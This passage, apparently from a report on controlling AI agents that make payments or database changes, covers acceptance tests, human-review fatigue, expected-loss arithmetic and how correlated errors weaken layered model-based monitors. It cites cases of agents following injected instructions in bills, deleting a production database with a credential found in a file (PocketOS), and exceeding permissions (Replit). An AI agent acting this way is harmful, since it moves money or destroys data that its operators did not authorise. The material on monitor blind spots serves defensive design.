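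Two of the draft's recommendations guard against wishful thinking: testers should be independent of the people who built the system, and the firm should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. The draft acknowledges that setting a pass mark in advance is harder when the system is an agent.

An agent can reach the right answer by the wrong steps, as Wang and colleagues pointed out in their survey of agent traces. Suppose a test asks an agent how much a company owes a supplier, and the correct answer is $4,200. The agent queries the staging database instead of production, but it passes because somebody copied the production data to staging that morning. A month later the copy is out of date, and the agent pays the wrong amount. The agent would have failed the original test if the test had also checked the tool call, which shows which database the agent queried.

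The FSB's draft accordingly suggests monitoring an agent's specific actions as well as its output. An acceptance test, which a system must pass before a firm puts it to use, can do the same. For an agent that pays invoices, the tests might include these:

| Situation | Required result | What the trace must show |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary $98 bill | The supplier receives $98 | The agent looked up the payee in the production records |
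| The bank pays, but its reply is lost | The supplier receives $98 once | The retry used the same idempotency key |
| The bill contains an injected instruction | Only the supplier is paid | The agent never proposed a payment to the attacker |
| The payment needs approval | No money moves until a person agrees | The request showed the payee and amount from the tool call |
| An operator stops the agent halfway | No payment goes out after the stop | The harness listed the unfinished invoices |

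In the third test, a deterministic check might block the attacker's payment, and the balances would be correct. The attempted payment would still show that the agent followed the injected text, and the bank would want to know this before giving the agent a tool that the check doesn't cover.

A trace test that requires one exact sequence of tool calls can be too strict, because it will fail an agent that sensibly looks up the supplier twice. The test works better if it specifies which calls must happen, which must not, and which arguments matter.

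Testers also need to reword the instructions and repeat each test many times. The draft notes that small changes in wording can significantly alter a language model's output, and that a system may be able to do a task without doing it consistently. An agent that succeeds in 95 per cent of runs has only a 77 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row.

The number of test runs limits what the bank can conclude. If an agent makes no errors in *n* independent runs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. So 300 clean runs support a claim that fewer than 1 per cent of payments go wrong, and 3,000 support a claim of fewer than 0.1 per cent. At 500 payments a day, an error rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean one wrong payment every two days. The calculation also assumes that the test invoices resemble real ones, but a team that writes its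 own may leave out the unusual invoices that cause errors.

The results apply only to the version the bank tested. If the bank changes the model, the instructions, a tool or a permission, it needs to run the tests again. A supplier's unannounced update is harder to deal with because the bank doesn't know it needs to retest. The bank can ask in its contract for a fixed version of the model, and run a small set of tests every morning before the agent starts paying invoices.

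## Where checks before execution fit among other controls

Testing an agent before deployment reduces the number of mistakes it makes, but some will still reach the bank or the database. A company then depends on the controls around the agent, each of which works against only some kinds of failure.

### Six failures and six controls

The table gives one case for each kind of failure, with an estimate of what each control would have done if somebody had set it up well in advance. "Perhaps" means the result would have depended on what a model or a person detected.

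| Failure and case | Restricted permissions | Deterministic check | Model-based check | Human approval | Monitoring and reconciliation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target: PocketOS | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Too late | Yes, after a delay |
| Wrong amount: Citibank's Revlon payment | No | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps, with the total on screen | Too late | Only slowly, through the courts |
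| Excess permission: Replit | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Too late | Yes |
| Planted instruction: the AgentDojo electricity bill | No | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Too late | Unlikely |
| Repeated action: Knight | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Poor choice within limits: AllPath's refused purchases | No | No | Perhaps | Yes | Partly | No |

Deterministic checks do best here, but hindsight makes them look better than they are. Each "yes" in that column depends on a different rule: refuse volume deletions, compare the payment with the interest received, refuse writes during a freeze, pay only known accounts, and cap the running total. A company that had written any four of these rules could still have suffered the loss addressed by the one it lacked.

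Monitoring seldom stops the action that triggers an alarm, but it can stop the next one. It also helps with recovery, which can't start until someone notices the loss.

### Expected loss and false refusals

Suppose an agent proposes N actions and a share p of them are harmful. A check misses a share m of the harmful ones. Each harmful action that takes effect costs L at first, and the company fails to recover a share u of that. If the check also refuses a share f of the correct actions, then:

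- expected loss = N · p · m · u · L
- false refusals = N · (1 − p) · f

This example uses 10,000 actions, with p = 0.1%, m = 4.2% and f = 7%. The values of m and f come from Althoubi's test of shell commands, which measured invalid commands rather than harmful ones, so they are only illustrative for payments or database changes.

- Harmful actions proposed: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10
- Harmful actions that pass: 10 × 0.042 ≈ 0.4
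- Harmful actions refused: about 9.6
- Correct actions refused: 9,990 × 0.07 ≈ 699

The check blocks about 709 actions, and only about 1 in 74 of those is harmful. It may still be well worth having. If each harmful action costs $5,000 and the company recovers half of that, the check cuts the expected loss from $25,000 to $1,050.

Better detection would hardly improve the ratio of 1 in 74, because even with a check that caught every harmful action, only 1 refusal in 71 would be correct. The ratio depends mostly on how f compares with p, and f would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent for half of the refusals to be correct. A safer agent would make the ratio worse. If only 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, about 1 refusal in 730 would be correct.

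A company can also choose a less thorough check. Althoubi's tests of grammar and program name missed half of the invalid commands but refused no valid ones. At those rates, five harmful actions would pass, for an expected loss of $12,500, and there would be no false refusals. The fuller check saves another $11,450 but produces 699 false refusals, so it is the better choice if each false refusal costs less than about $16.

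The formula treats u as fixed, but the actions a check misses may be harder than average to recover from, because many of them raise no error. As Althoubi points out, a system that rolls back when it detects an error does nothing after a silent failure. The value of u may also be unknown for days. PocketOS got its data back only after two days, according to Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*.

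The average L can also obscure rare but very large losses. If one harmful action in 1,000 costs $10 million, that adds $10,000 to the average L. A company that could not survive a $10 million loss needs a hard limit to prevent one, even if it could afford the average loss.

### A person who reviews every refusal

A false refusal causes little trouble if the harness returns the reason to the agent and the agent finds another way to do the task, but more if a person has to review it. Reviewing 709 refusals at five minutes each would take about 59 hours, and the reviewer would see a harmful action about once every six hours.

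Few people stay alert under those conditions. Suppose the reviewer can override the check and refuses only 13.6 per cent of the harmful actions, as the testers in Anthropic's study did. The reviewer then releases 8.3 of the 9.6 harmful actions that the check stopped. With the 0.4 that the check missed, nearly nine of the ten harmful actions take effect. People in Yan's experiment who judged each action did better, approving about 40 per cent of the overreach. At that rate, about four of the ten would take effect.

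Sending more actions to a reviewer can therefore make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, about two thirds of them dangerous. The simulated reviewer judged the first 25 actions perfectly, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further action, to a minimum of 20 per cent. When the reviewer saw every action, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones went through, compared with 42 per cent when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions. The 42 per cent includes dangerous actions that nobody reviewed.

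Turan assumed that fatigue curve and did not test it on people, so the exact optimum means little. But the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers fell during a session, which fits the general idea of fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft similarly argued in a response to a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

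The company can also make some refusals final, so that a reviewer cannot release a payment over a hard limit out of habit. For refusals that a person may override, the company needs evidence that the person actually reviews them, because if approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and planting wrong proposals that the system will block even if the reviewer approves them.

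### When two checks multiply their protection

A company might instead add a second automatic check. A harmful action then gets through only if both checks miss it:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the errors are independent, the last term is the second check's ordinary miss rate, and the two rates multiply. Two independent checks that each miss 4.2 per cent would together miss 0.18 per cent. This multiplication is the usual argument for layers of defence, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it needs correcting when the errors are not independent.

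Adding a second check also increases false refusals, because either check can refuse an action. If those errors are also independent, two checks that each refuse 7 per cent of correct actions would together refuse 13.5 per cent, or about 1,350 of the 9,990 in the example above. The second check would add about 650 false refusals and stop at most 0.4 more harmful actions.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on agents' actions miss the same cases. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a check should block. One check was a set of 174 rules that searched an action's text for dangerous patterns. The others were language models that read the action and gave a verdict.

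| Pair of checks | Separate miss rates | Predicted if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Each of the two language models missed 59 harmful actions, about a tenth of the total, and 29 of those were the same ones. So when one model missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time. The rules missed seven of the 59 actions that one of the models missed, which is close to their overall miss rate.

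Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks, n = ln P / ln g. P is the share of harmful actions that every check missed, and g is the geometric mean of each check's miss rate. By this measure, the two language models together were equivalent to 1.3 independent checks, and the rules with one model were equivalent to 2.1.

A more accurate check doesn't necessarily add protection. When Yang added rules about cloud services, the rule set's own miss rate fell from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent (counting escalations to a person as misses). But the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three language models had let through, because the models already recognised the cases those rules covered.

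The measured miss rate also depends on how escalations are counted. One model answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate was 9.8 per cent if those answers counted as misses and 1.4 per cent if they counted as catches, which assumes that a person then refuses all 47 actions.

These results don't show that the errors of a rule set and a model are always independent. Yang found no significant link between them but could not rule one out. The rules and the test actions came from the same project, and nobody adapted an attack to get past the checks. On one set of actions, mostly involving cloud services and software infrastructure, the rules missed 52.9 per cent. Every check missed most of the risky commands collected by another team, and on those commands the pairs of rules and models were only about halfway between full dependence and independence.

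### Why a second language model may repeat the mistake

Two language models can fail on the same cases because they learned from similar text, see the same incomplete evidence, or face cases that are hard for any reader. Yang attributes between 32 and 62 per cent of the excess shared misses to the difficulty of the cases, depending on the method of calculation, and doesn't claim to know the cause of the rest.

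A second model from another company adds less than a second independent check. In Yang's test, an OpenAI model and a DeepSeek model were together worth about 1.3 independent checks when escalations counted as misses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies, so newer models may not remove the problem.

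A large panel has the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the panel has 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

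However, the gain from a second model may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one such review and one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. That was not significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model found. Even so, correlated errors only reduce the value of a second model, and Yang's second model still halved the misses of the first.

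Giving a check different evidence may improve it more than using a different model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged a tool's explicit error in 91 per cent of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59 per cent. A second model that reads the same plausible value has no better reason to doubt it. If an agent has taken an account number from a forged invoice, comparing it with the company's own supplier records can reveal the mistake, but reading the invoice again probably can't.

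Someone also has to decide which rules code should check and which a model should judge, and models make this decision poorly. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) studied the rules of a working credit agent and found that every model tested tended to overstate what a verifier could check. The rates of overstatement are uncertain because they come from only 24 conditions that needed judgement, but all the models erred in the same direction. The paper recommends deciding in advance which rules go to code and which go to a model.

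### Why databases and payments need different mixes

The same check can be worth its cost on payments and not on database changes, because u differs so much. Suppose, with invented figures, that each harmful action costs $5,000 before recovery. Good backups leave 5 per cent of a database loss unrecovered, while 80 per cent of a mistaken instant payment is gone for good. With the same 10,000 actions and the same check as before:

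| | Database changes | Instant payments |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the check | $2,500 | $40,000 |
| Expected loss with the check | $105 | $1,680 |
| Highest cost per false refusal at which the check pays | about $3.40 | about $55 |

A false refusal costs $5 if an employee who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes on it. At that cost, the check is well worth using for payments but not for database changes.

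For the database, the company would do better to use a check that rarely refuses correct work, such as a limit on the number of rows changed, and to rehearse large changes on a copy. A rehearsal can reveal mistakes that no rule describes, and it delays only the agent. The company can spend the money it saves on backups that the agent can't reach, practice restoring them, and alarms that go off while the old data still exists.

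A company can't test a payment on a copy of the supplier's bank account, so it has to lower the other terms in the formula. A list of known payees lowers m for planted instructions, an idempotency key lowers m for repeated payments, and limits on single payments and running totals lower L. To bring the expected loss on payments down to $105, the same as for the database, by limits alone, the company would have to cut the average harmful payment from $5,000 to about $310. Limits that tight would block many genuine invoices, so some larger payments will need a person's approval.

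A company can also make its payments easier to recover by holding them before they go to the bank. If the harness keeps each non-urgent payment in a queue for two hours, an employee who spots a mistake in that time can cancel the payment without anyone else's consent. The delay seldom matters for an invoice due on Friday, but it rules the method out for a trade.

The division between databases and payments has exceptions. If an agent sends customers' records to a stranger, backups can't make the records secret again, so an agent that can export data needs the same kind of prevention as one that can make payments. A mistaken transfer between two accounts of the same company is as easy to reverse as many database changes.

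### Can strict permissions replace checks, or checks replace permissions?

For some tasks, least privilege makes checks unnecessary, because an agent that can do only what its task requires has no means of doing the harm the checks would catch. If an agent writes reports through a read-only login, for example, nobody has to inspect its commands for deletions.

Restricting permissions fails when the harmful action and the useful one need the same permission. An agent that pays bills must be able to send money, and that permission also lets it send the wrong amount, pay the same bill twice or pay an attacker's account. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents can stay within their permissions and still go beyond their task. Four of the six rows in the table of failures have "no" under restricted permissions for this reason.

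The company could narrow the permission until it allows only one payment of $98 to one account. But enforcing that permission would require comparing each proposed payment with those terms before it ran, and that comparison is a deterministic check. AP2's mandates work this way. So the claim is true for payments only if such checks count as permissions.

An agent can bypass a check before execution if it finds a credential in a file, as at PocketOS, but the permissions on that credential still apply. This is one difficulty with relying on a check instead of strict permissions. A company might prefer to do so because broad permissions are convenient and a good enough check would stop the few dangerous actions.

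Permissions also limit how much a missed error can cost. In the worked example, 0.42 harmful actions got past the check. Suppose each did the worst that the agent's credential allowed, and the company could recover nothing. If the credential allowed the agent to delete a database worth $1 million, the expected loss would be $420,000. If it allowed changes to only a single column, and the worst such change cost $2,000, the expected loss would be $840. Achieving the same reduction by improving the check would mean cutting the number of harmful actions it misses by a factor of 500, whereas an administrator can often narrow a credential in an afternoon.
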